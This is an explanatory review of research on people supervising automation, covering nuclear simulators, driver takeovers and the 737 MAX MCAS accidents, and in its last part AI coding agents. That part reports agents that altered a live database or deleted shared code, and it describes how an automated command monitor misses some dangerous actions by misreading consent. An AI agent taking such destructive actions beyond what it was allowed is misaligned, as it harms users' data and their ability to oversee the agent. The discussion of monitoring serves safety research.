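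Bainbridge's argument fits the tradeoff at the center of Wickens's defense of levels of automation, in which more automation helps while it works but leaves people performing worse when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) found the effect in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. People who had relied on more automation did worse after a failure, apparently because they had lost track of the situation.

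A higher degree of automation can still be the better choice even if people respond worse when it fails. Suppose the automation fails once in every 1,000 tasks. Increasing the degree of automation reduces the share of ordinary tasks that people mishandle from 2% to 1%, but raises the share of failures they mishandle from 20% to 60%. Over 10,000 tasks, the increase prevents about 100 ordinary mistakes and adds 4 mishandled failures. It is worthwhile unless a mishandled failure does more than about 25 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which is quite possible in an aircraft but unlikely in an office.

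Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether the effect appears in realistic work. Expert operators worked in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator while the researchers varied how much of the operating procedures the machine carried out. As the researchers described in their 2024 reply to critics, a valve stuck open during a routine test of the pressure relief system. A disturbance such as a leak then required the same system to work, and later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the fault again. Each time, the crews had to close another valve quickly enough to prevent a loss of coolant.

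The degree of automation did not significantly affect response time or performance. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, although the operators said they found more automation challenging.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limited this conclusion. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, added in 2024 that the sample was small and that the operators rated the importance of plant readings after each scenario, when hindsight could have helped them. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the fault had recurred throughout the scenario, so the operators were not recalling a single event. They had also added data from two more scenarios, which considerably increased the analysis's statistical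 power, and still found no effect on response time or performance.

This makes a large effect in that control room less likely, but several differences between the experiments could explain why only one group found a trade-off. The nuclear operators were professionals who worked in crews with written procedures, whereas in simpler laboratory tasks one person often works alone with unfamiliar automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had already raised this concern in their response to Kaber, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

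The type of failure may matter as much as the people supervising the automation. In the nuclear simulator, the stuck valve stopped the automation partway through its procedure, which gave the crews a reason to investigate and a chance to see the fault before it became urgent. Automation that keeps acting on a false reading doesn't give its supervisors that reason, so the control room experiment is only a limited guide to how crews would handle it.

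The time available to respond might also account for some of the difference. An operator who needs an extra minute to understand a fault may still succeed if the fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous, so automation could slow people down without making the outcome worse. The same loss of awareness could be fatal in a system where faults develop faster. This would not explain why the nuclear study found no effect on response times.

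Jamieson and Skraaning have a good case against treating the lumberjack effect as a universal law, but they have not shown that a designer can safely ignore it, especially when someone without professional training supervises a fast machine.

### What the driving studies measured

A car driver is often such a supervisor. Under SAE's driving levels, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

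Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because drivers had to do very different things. In one study, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest average came from a study in which the car gave a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time usually check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking control, so a long takeover time may reflect caution.

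The table shows which conditions affected takeover time. It gives the average change when researchers altered one condition within a study and kept the others the same.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Driver using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 s longer |
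| An alert instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alert | 1.41 s shorter |

The last row supports the case for better interfaces, but it rests on only a few studies, and the statistical model gives smaller reductions in takeover time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that once an alert includes sound or vibration, further refinements may bring only small gains. They recommended preparing drivers better and using longer-range sensors to give them enough time. They also found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

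Averages are a poor basis for setting the alarm distance. In the truck example, anyone who takes longer than 2.5 seconds will hit the truck. If takeover times average 2.15 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, more than a quarter of drivers will be too slow. The published averages may also be too low, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers have less reason to hurry in a simulator.

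A driver can take over quickly and still respond badly. Some studies found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviews ways to assess whether drivers understand the situation when they take over, which response time does not measure.

A more recent review of 100 articles, with a search that ran to 2025, examined how much warning drivers should get. Researchers had recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, this gave drivers about 6 seconds more than the roughly 2.65 seconds they needed to take over. With the two combined, the alarm for the car approaching the truck would sound about 260 meters away instead of 150. But if an alarm sounds before anything seems wrong, drivers may dismiss it as false. The review therefore favors adaptive warnings, in which the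 car predicts how long its particular driver will need and adds a margin. To do this, the car must monitor both the driver's state and the road ahead.

Other recent work examines the period before a takeover. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a 59-study review published on a UK government website, found that drivers using Level 2 systems had lower attention and situation awareness than people driving manually. It recommended clearer interfaces, alerts that use more than one sense, better training, and systems that monitor the driver. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis prompted by mixed results in earlier studies of partial automation. Those mixed results are a reason for caution about any single figure for how much attention drivers lose.

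### The failures most experiments leave out

Almost none of this evidence concerns systemic failures, such as automation meeting conditions that nobody had planned for. Kanaan and Donmez, in another contribution to the 2024 exchange, reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and compared the failures in them with Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. They could classify 93 failure events. Most of the studies involved unexpected or hidden modes, and 22 used takeover scenarios that could result from elementary failures, such as a hardware fault. Only two used systemic failures.

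Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons. Researchers may not know how new technology will fail, may lack the resources to build realistic failures, or may not need them to answer their research question. Convenience could also be a reason. An experimenter can make an automated car request a takeover at the same point on the road for every participant, and can measure response time from the moment of the request.

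The psychologist Shayne Loft has criticized laboratory research on automation, including his own. Participants typically experience a fixed number of failures at random, so they can learn only how often the machine fails. In the aviation and defense settings he has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced people learn when to be suspicious. Experiments could therefore underestimate experts in familiar conditions and overestimate ordinary drivers, who may go years without a failure and then face one without warning.

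In the truck example, stopping in time depended on an alarm at 150 meters. If the car does not recognize the truck, no alarm sounds, and the driver has to look up in time. Suppose a driver who is reading glances at the road every 4 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to brake after seeing the truck. With 2.5 seconds left to start braking, the driver must look up within the first second, so the chance of stopping in time is one in four. A louder alarm would not improve those odds, because the alarm never sounds. A lower speed would improve them, and a second kind of sensor might.

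## What aircraft accidents show, above all the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle at which its wings meet the air. On both flights the left sensor gave false readings, and the software that pushed the nose down, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), relied on that sensor alone. Investigators and researchers agree on most of this, but they disagree about what sort of failure it was and therefore about how to fix it.

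### How MCAS worked

The angle between a wing and the oncoming air is the *angle of attack*. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface along the back of the tail's horizontal stabilizer. They can also *trim* the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer, so they don't have to hold the control column against a steady force. A stabilizer tilted far enough the wrong way can overpower the elevator.

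The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), MCAS is part of a system that trims the aircraft automatically and improves its handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains that Boeing designed MCAS to imitate the column feel and pitching behavior of the older model because the MAX's certification was based on that model.

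MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. In the original design, it worked like this:

1. The flight control computer read the angle of attack from one sensor.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to about 10 seconds.
3. The pilot could trim the nose back up with thumb switches on the control column. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset.
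4. Five seconds later, if the reading was still too high, MCAS gave another nose-down command.

The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, and that even a brief use of the thumb switches reset the system. Suppose each command moves the stabilizer 10 units. A pilot who trims back all 10 every time stays level, but if the pilot trims back only 3, the stabilizer ends each cycle 7 units further out of place, for a total of 21 units after three cycles.

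Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training before the first crash. The aircraft was also supposed to display the message AOA DISAGREE when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. According to Dekker and Woods, the message did not work on 80% of the fleet.

### The Lion Air crew

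Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. As the nose lifted, the captain's *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Barshi and colleagues emphasize that the crew's confusion began then, before MCAS activated. Alerts soon showed that the left and right altitude and airspeed readings disagreed, and that there was a difference in the pressure that gives the column its feel. None of them identified the angle-of-attack sensor as the source. The left and right instruments on a 737 are largely separate systems, so the pilots had to work out for themselves which side was wrong.

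The captain asked the first officer to perform the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer did not respond. The first officer then had trouble finding the written checklist, and there is no evidence that the crew finished it. Barshi and colleagues see signs of severe stress in this. That is plausible, since a stall warning was shaking the captain's control column, but they are inferring it from a transcript.

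The crew unknowingly armed MCAS when they retracted the flaps. When the nose began to drop, the captain ordered the flaps partly out again and trimmed the nose back up. If the flaps had stayed there, MCAS would have remained inactive and the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps went back up, with no discussion in the published transcript, and MCAS resumed. The captain kept countering it until it had activated 21 times.

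The captain never mentioned this to the first officer. When he handed over the controls, the aircraft was in trim and flying properly, but the first officer did not trim back far enough after the next MCAS commands, and the aircraft dived into the sea. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the crash came 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died. The captain had been supervising MCAS quite well without knowing it existed, so he couldn't tell his colleague how to do the same.

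### The Ethiopian Airlines crew

On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a *runaway stabilizer*, one that keeps moving when it should not. Pilots were to switch off the electric trim motor and move the stabilizer with a hand wheel connected to the tail by cables.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 tried to recover this way on March 10, 2019. According to the *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), the left stick shaker came on immediately after takeoff, and the nose then pitched down four times without a command from the crew.

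Switching off the electric motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' thumb switches. The stabilizer was already well out of position, and at the aircraft's high speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They switched the motor back on, which also reactivated MCAS, and it pushed the nose down again. The crew did not recover, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff.

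The Ethiopian bureau attributed the accident to MCAS acting on the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, which the Ethiopian report had omitted. The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the accident. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reports that the NTSB also faulted the investigation for not sufficiently considering the crew's performance.

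These objections do not change the account of the sequence of MCAS commands, but they affect the choice of remedy. The more of the necessary information the second crew already had, the less a better display or manual would have helped them.

### A cutout that MCAS disabled

The 737 already had a defense against a runaway stabilizer. A switch under the cockpit floor stops the electric trim motor if the pilot moves the column against the trim. But Boeing designed MCAS to act while a pilot is pulling back, when the switch would have stopped it, so the design disables the switch whenever MCAS is active.

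| System trimming the nose down | What happens when the pilot pulls back |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | The motor stops |
| Speed trim system | The motor stops |
| MCAS | The motor keeps running |

Barshi and colleagues, including Mauro and Mumaw, built a formal model of this part of the aircraft. Engineers could predict exactly what it would do, but a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not. Barshi and colleagues call this "apparent non-determinism" and class it as a mode error. The formal comparison of machine and user model can find this sort of defect.

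They suggest making the difference clear to pilots through a prominent mode display, an alert or training. A message that MCAS was trimming would need no new sensor, since the information is already in the computer. The alternative, keeping the switch working at all times, would have defeated the purpose of MCAS.

The analysis covers one small part of the trim system, and Barshi and colleagues did it after the accidents, when they knew where to look. Designers would have had to pick out that part from everything else on the aircraft. The model also would not have shown that one bad sensor could activate MCAS unless somebody had included the sensor. Barshi and colleagues therefore make a good case that the method could have found a real defect with little effort, but not that it would have prevented the crashes.

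### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order on November 18, 2020. Its review identified seven safety issues. The table classifies the main changes and shows where each might have interrupted the events leading to the accidents.

| Change | Type | Effect on the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and does not act on a false reading from one | Architecture | MCAS would not have started on either flight |
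| MCAS acts only once until the measured angle returns to a low value | Architecture | The commands would not have continued after the first |
| MCAS stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft | Architecture | Either crew could have held the nose up with the column |
| AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX | Interface | Both crews would have had a direct clue to the faulty sensor |
| Eight new or revised crew procedures, with additional training | Neither | The crews might have recognized the problem and responded sooner |
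| The flight control computers check each other's trim commands | Architecture | Intended mainly for another fault, which the review uncovered |
| Repairers independently check a sensor's calibration | Neither | Could have caught the Lion Air sensor before the flight |

Comparing the sensors helps most, because it works whatever has gone wrong with a sensor. The two faults were different. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that a repair company had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor and that the airline's mechanic had not detected it. Better calibration would not have protected the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor from a bird.

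An airliner in normal flight can do without MCAS, so MCAS can stop when the comparison shows that its sensors disagree, without identifying the bad one. A flight control system that the aircraft needed all the time would have to keep working despite the disagreement.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. Bainbridge had reached much the same conclusion about failures that develop too fast for an operator. For stabilizer failures, the FAA decided that a better-informed pilot was not a sufficient safeguard. It still relied on pilots, though, and revised their procedures after taking comments. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that the FAA also had to approve each US operator's new training program.

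In December 2022, Congress added requirements for an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which supplements the two sensors with a value calculated from other measurements, and for a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years from the certification of the MAX 10, a longer version of the aircraft, to fit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly. The calculated value is an architecture change. Shutting off a warning is mostly an interface change, but it deals with false warnings, which the 2020 changes to MCAS did not address. On the Lion Air flight, a bad sensor could still have set off the captain's stick shaker even if MCAS had never moved the tail.

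### Three readings of the accidents

The Lion Air flight is the best evidence for people who blame missing information. Nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed, the cockpit did not show what was moving the stabilizer, and no alert named the faulty sensor. Mumaw's list of what an interface should convey includes whether the data are valid and how to intervene. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, he applies the list to automation that "performs as designed" as well as to automation that breaks. If the display had shown a message about MCAS, the captain might have told the first officer what to watch for, or used the switches that would have stopped MCAS.

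However, AOA DISAGREE would have been one more alert for a crew already struggling with several. It would have been more specific than the others, but the pilots would still have had to connect it to the stabilizer's movement. The Ethiopian crew's information was far from perfect, but they did disconnect the trim motor, and their trouble at the end was that they could not move the stabilizer by hand.

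Others see an ordinary engineering mistake. Aircraft designers have known for decades that sensors fail, and comparing two of them is a standard precaution. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, published by the US Senate's commerce committee, lists existing airworthiness rules that the original aircraft did not meet, covering each of the six design issues in the FAA's review. If the list is right, Boeing needed to follow existing rules and did not need a new theory of supervision. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* quotes Boeing as saying that its changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again.

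This is convincing about MCAS but less reassuring about the next system. In 2009, as an older Turkish Airlines 737 approached Amsterdam, one of its radio altimeters wrongly indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level. The automatic throttle cut the thrust as if for landing. The autopilot, which was using the other altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path until the aircraft stalled. Nine people died. That aircraft also had a second sensor that worked. Engineers can fix each such case by comparing the sensor readings better, but they must first recognize that the automatic function could be dangerous when its input is wrong.

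Dekker and Woods see the accidents as a failure to design for supervision. MCAS had enough authority to move the stabilizer faster than the pilots could counter with their thumb switches, and it renewed its commands. It was also hard to redirect, because turning off the stabilizer motor to stop it disabled the pilots' own electric trim. A separate switch for MCAS would have let the Ethiopian crew turn off the software and keep the motor. In *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants pilots to be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and to keep ultimate authority over the aircraft.

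Arguably, the redesign made MCAS safer mainly by leaving the crew less to supervise, and a separate switch adds little once the system has two sensors and a limit on its authority. But that limit is the part of the redesign that provides for a failure of the sensor comparison, so it supports Dekker and Woods's advice to plan for a machine that is wrong, even though it requires little from a supervisor.

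MCAS's failure to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors best explains why it activated on these flights. It does not explain why a false activation was so hard to survive, which had more to do with the lack of any limit on MCAS's authority and the pilots' awkward choice over whether to cut off the trim motor. Missing information explains much of the first accident but rather less of the second.

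### Eighteen cases

If the MAX accidents were only a basic mistake, other accidents should not closely resemble them. The eighteen cases that Rayo and colleagues reanalyzed allow a broader comparison. They used a method Woods describes as automation-centered process tracing, following the automation's behavior through each event to see how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved. An ordinary accident investigation also reconstructs the sequence, but usually to establish the causes of one event.

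Woods reports six findings without naming the individual cases. The examples below come from the MAX accidents.

| Finding by Rayo and colleagues | Example from the MAX |
|---|---|
| Automated systems can interfere with the crew or with one another | MCAS repeatedly undid the captain's trim |
| Automatic protections against failure can themselves fail | The stick shaker warned of a stall that was not happening |
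| Connections between systems can spread a failure | One sensor set off the stall warning, caused other alerts and activated MCAS |
| More complex automation can make misbehavior harder to diagnose | Several alerts appeared, but none named the sensor |
| Crews can struggle to keep the automation suitably configured as events unfold | Raising the flaps armed MCAS without the crew's knowledge |
| Time limits what crews can do, and misbehavior can speed events up | The trouble began at takeoff, close to the ground |

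The findings fit the MAX accidents closely, but this is not independent confirmation, because those accidents may be among the eighteen and findings this general would fit many accidents.

Rayo and colleagues found that one automated system can hide another's misbehavior, and that a system compensating for a fault elsewhere can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder to recover from. They also found several ways that systems that inform the crew can affect systems that control the aircraft. On the MAX, the left angle-of-attack sensor supplied data to both kinds of system. An engineer who tests the displays and the flight controls separately could miss such a link.

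Similar problems have led to official action on other aircraft. The *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* records a 2016 British recommendation that the European regulator require changes to the Saab 2000, a turboprop airliner, so that the autopilot would not create a potential hazard when pilots pushed or pulled against it. The recommendation followed an incident on a Loganair flight. The regulator then reviewed the design and compared it with other certified autopilots. The case is a very direct example of the first finding, and the suggested remedy was again a change in how the machine responds.

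As early as 2006, the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research institute, reviewed 37 accidents involving people and automation in aviation, other vehicles and process control. Collections like this can reveal ways that automation fails, but not how often it fails.

### The wider record

A study with a broader selection of cases found more mixed results. For a master's thesis at MIT, Perez Gago (2025) analyzed how airline crews responded to system failures, using final investigation reports published around the world from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately more often. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures were better than in an earlier study of the 1990s. Responses to autoflight failures and to instrument and navigation failures were poor in both periods, and responses to fuel system failures were also poor in the later period.

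Perez Gago found that crews responded appropriately more often when they first learned of a hydraulic or electrical failure from a message on the aircraft's central alerting system. The messages brought no substantial improvement for failures of instruments and navigation, fuel or autoflight. She links the difficulty with autoflight and instruments to the complexity of these systems and their growing use of sensors, which make it hard to understand a failure and predict what will follow. For example, a message that a hydraulic pump has failed gives the crew most of what they need, but if the message is that two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, they still have to work out which other systems use the bad one.

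These are correlations, and newer aircraft may belong to airlines with better training. Investigators also choose which events to examine in depth. Still, the contrast between types of failure is some of the best evidence in the accident record that alerts help with simple systems but are much less reliable with complex ones. A better alert, such as one that lists the affected functions, might be more reliable.

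Hörhager (2025), of TU Wien, studied less serious events in *Aircraft automation and human performance*. He analyzed 496 pilot reports about automation from 2017 to 2024 in NASA's voluntary reporting system. The problems included straying from an assigned altitude or route, low or unstable approaches, terrain warnings and programming errors. He also examined dependence on automation, loss of skill and distraction. He had the coding checked for agreement between coders, which makes the categories more trustworthy. But pilots decide whether to file a report, so the reports do not give a rate per flight.

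Critics of cockpit automation generally concede its benefits. Hörhager acknowledges that pilots mostly view automation favorably and that accident rates are falling. Woods and Sarter wrote in 1998 that the new technology had improved economics and safety. In Claims Journal (2013), Patrick Veillette, a pilot with a doctorate on cockpit automation, said that automatic throttles, computer navigation and other automation had made flying safer, even though pilots did not always understand what the systems were doing.

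*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used regression on US accident records from 1983 to 1999 to try to separate automation from other causes. The contribution of mechanical problems to total accidents was statistically significant (F(1,14) = 5.02, p = 0.042), but that of automation problems was not. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis had only about sixteen data points, presumably one per year, so a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would not reach significance. The study is reasonable evidence that automation was not driving the accident rate in those years, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect, and its data end long before the MAX.

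### What accidents leave out

The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. The stick shaker came on, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim, trimmed by hand and continued to Jakarta. Hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of that flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

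This is a general problem with accident research. Recoveries are much less visible than crashes, but researchers need to study them to learn how well supervision works. In a 2023 study for the FAA, the Volpe Center found that pilots regularly deal with failures, malfunctions and unexpected system behavior during normal operations. A collection of accidents leaves out nearly all of these events.

Mistakes that seem to have caused a crash may also be common on safe flights. KUNC's *Air Safety on Autopilot Problems Spur Investigation* (2011) describes a study group that examined thousands of normal flights and hundreds of incidents and accidents. Safety auditors saw manual flying errors on one in four normal flights, and most of the accidents also involved manual flying.

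Suppose that one flight in a million crashes and that 60% of the crashes involve a manual flying error. Per million flights, about 250,000 include such an error, and an average of 0.6 of those flights crash. The crash rate is therefore 2.4 per million flights with an error, compared with about 0.5 per million without one. The error makes a crash more than four times as likely, so it is worth preventing. But more than 99.999% of the flights with the error land safely, and an investigator who sees only the crashes would overestimate how much the error explains.

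Hindsight also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. An analyst who knows about MCAS can see that the Lion Air crew should have left the flaps out or switched off the trim motor, but the crew had 13 minutes, were dealing with a false stall warning, and could not identify what was happening.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy reports their conclusion that Boeing set the events in motion but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. If several factors were each necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that crash, so advocates of better displays, redundant sensors and better supervision can all correctly say that their remedy would have saved the aircraft. The accident alone can't show which remedy would prevent the most accidents in future, or at what cost. The redesigned MAX's later safety record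 can't show this either, because the FAA required the changes together, and the effect of the sensor comparison can't be separated from that of the new alerts and training.

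## Whether the argument carries over to AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from aircraft, power plants and cars. In slides from December 2025, Woods extends the argument to AI agents, AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. He predicts that agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that the consequences will grow as the agents become more capable. He therefore wants engineers to design agents that can coordinate with people and one another when something disrupts the work.

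AI agents will almost certainly misbehave at times, but remedies developed for aircraft cockpits may not suit them. The slides rely mainly on aviation research, including the eighteen-case re-analysis. Companies and researchers published more direct evidence during 2026, nearly all of it about coding agents, which write, run and change software.

### A coding agent and a live database

Suppose an online shop stores landline and mobile numbers for its 200,000 customers in two columns of a database. An engineer asks a coding agent to combine them into one column and tidy up afterward. The agent writes a program that keeps the mobile number if there is one and the landline number otherwise, and then deletes the two old columns. It tests the program on a copy with 1,000 invented customers, none of whom has both numbers, and every test passes. In the live database, 6,000 customers have both, so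 the program would destroy their landline numbers without raising an error.

The agent is a literal-minded machine here, because its tests don't show that the copy differs from the live data. Real agents have come close to this kind of accident. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, mentions an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. In another, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of some code.

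Each of the four views would change the shop's task differently.

| View | What changes | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Better interfaces | The plan and approval prompt show that the database is live, how many customers the program affects and which columns it deletes | The engineer reads them and thinks of customers with two numbers |
| A different division of work | The agent writes and tests the program, but only the engineer can run it on live data | The engineer inspects the live data first |
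| Joint activity | The agent converts 1,000 live customers, reports that about 30 had two numbers, and waits for instructions | The agent treats the conflict as a reason to stop |
| Layered control | The agent's account cannot delete columns, the old ones stay for 30 days, and a separate program compares the numbers before and after | Someone acts on the comparison within 30 days |

The prompt could also warn about the 6,000 customers, but only if a program counts them first. That count is new computation, so by the test used so far, adding the warning is partly an architecture change. The problem is still much easier to fix than the false altimeter, because a single database query would find the missing information.

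Joint activity requires being able to redirect the agent as well as pause it. Suppose the engineer notices the problem after the agent has converted 80,000 customers, and tells it to keep both numbers. If the agent applies the new rule only to the remaining 120,000, about 2,400 customers will still lose a number. The agent has to redo the first 80,000, which it can do only if the old columns still exist. Redirecting the agent therefore depends partly on being able to reverse what it has done.

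Current agents are not especially good at handling interruptions from users. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a test in which users interrupt an agent partway through a long web task, sometimes more than once. Even powerful models had difficulty handling the interruptions effectively and efficiently. Still, some evidence suggests that making agents work with people is worthwhile. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents working alone.

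### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code's original default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This does not prove they are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly every command if nearly every command were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they may think harder about a whole plan than about one command. Advocates of better interfaces could reasonably conclude that agents should ask for fewer, larger decisions. (Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error.)

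Anthropic then tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, in which a separate AI model checks commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

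Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of them, so together they would have stopped 89.6% instead of the 89.0% the check stopped alone. At their overall rejection rate, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the check and the testers did not fail independently.

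Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Engineers guarding their company's customer records would probably be more careful, though the experiment can't show how much more. The automated check has also done worse on real cases. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the check on 52 risky actions from its employees' sessions, and the check missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The engineer at the shop asked the agent to "tidy up afterward", which could easily be misclassified as consent to delete the columns.

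The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the check to make a bad decision. This independence makes the check less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes about what the user wants. But without the results of the commands, it cannot see what is in the database, so it would not discover the 6,000 customers.

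Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment's results if a single deliberate review works better than one of many prompts in a day, but the experiment did not test this. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that an automated check works better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If the shop's agent had no permission to delete columns, it could not delete them, whether or not anyone understood the command.

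### Watching and interrupting

Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

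Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, and similar to what good supervisors of other machines do. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption also does not always mean that someone caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show how often the agent made an error and nobody interrupted it.

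Most turns are also too short to tire anyone. The median lasted about 45 seconds, far less than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. But the longest 0.1% of turns passed that limit, growing from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who starts a turn that long is unlikely to watch all of it.

An agent can reduce the need for people to watch it by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. This is some of the best evidence that engineers can build machines that signal the way Klein and colleagues wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail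 to stop at the right moments. The shop's agent would stop only if it detected the conflicting numbers.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Another safeguard is to review the finished work. Software teams do this through *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before adding them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

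The company approached that goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table starts with a volume of 100 and applies the percentages that He and colleagues report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
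| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviews covered much of that code, and the share of pull requests that received one rose from about 19% to 84%.

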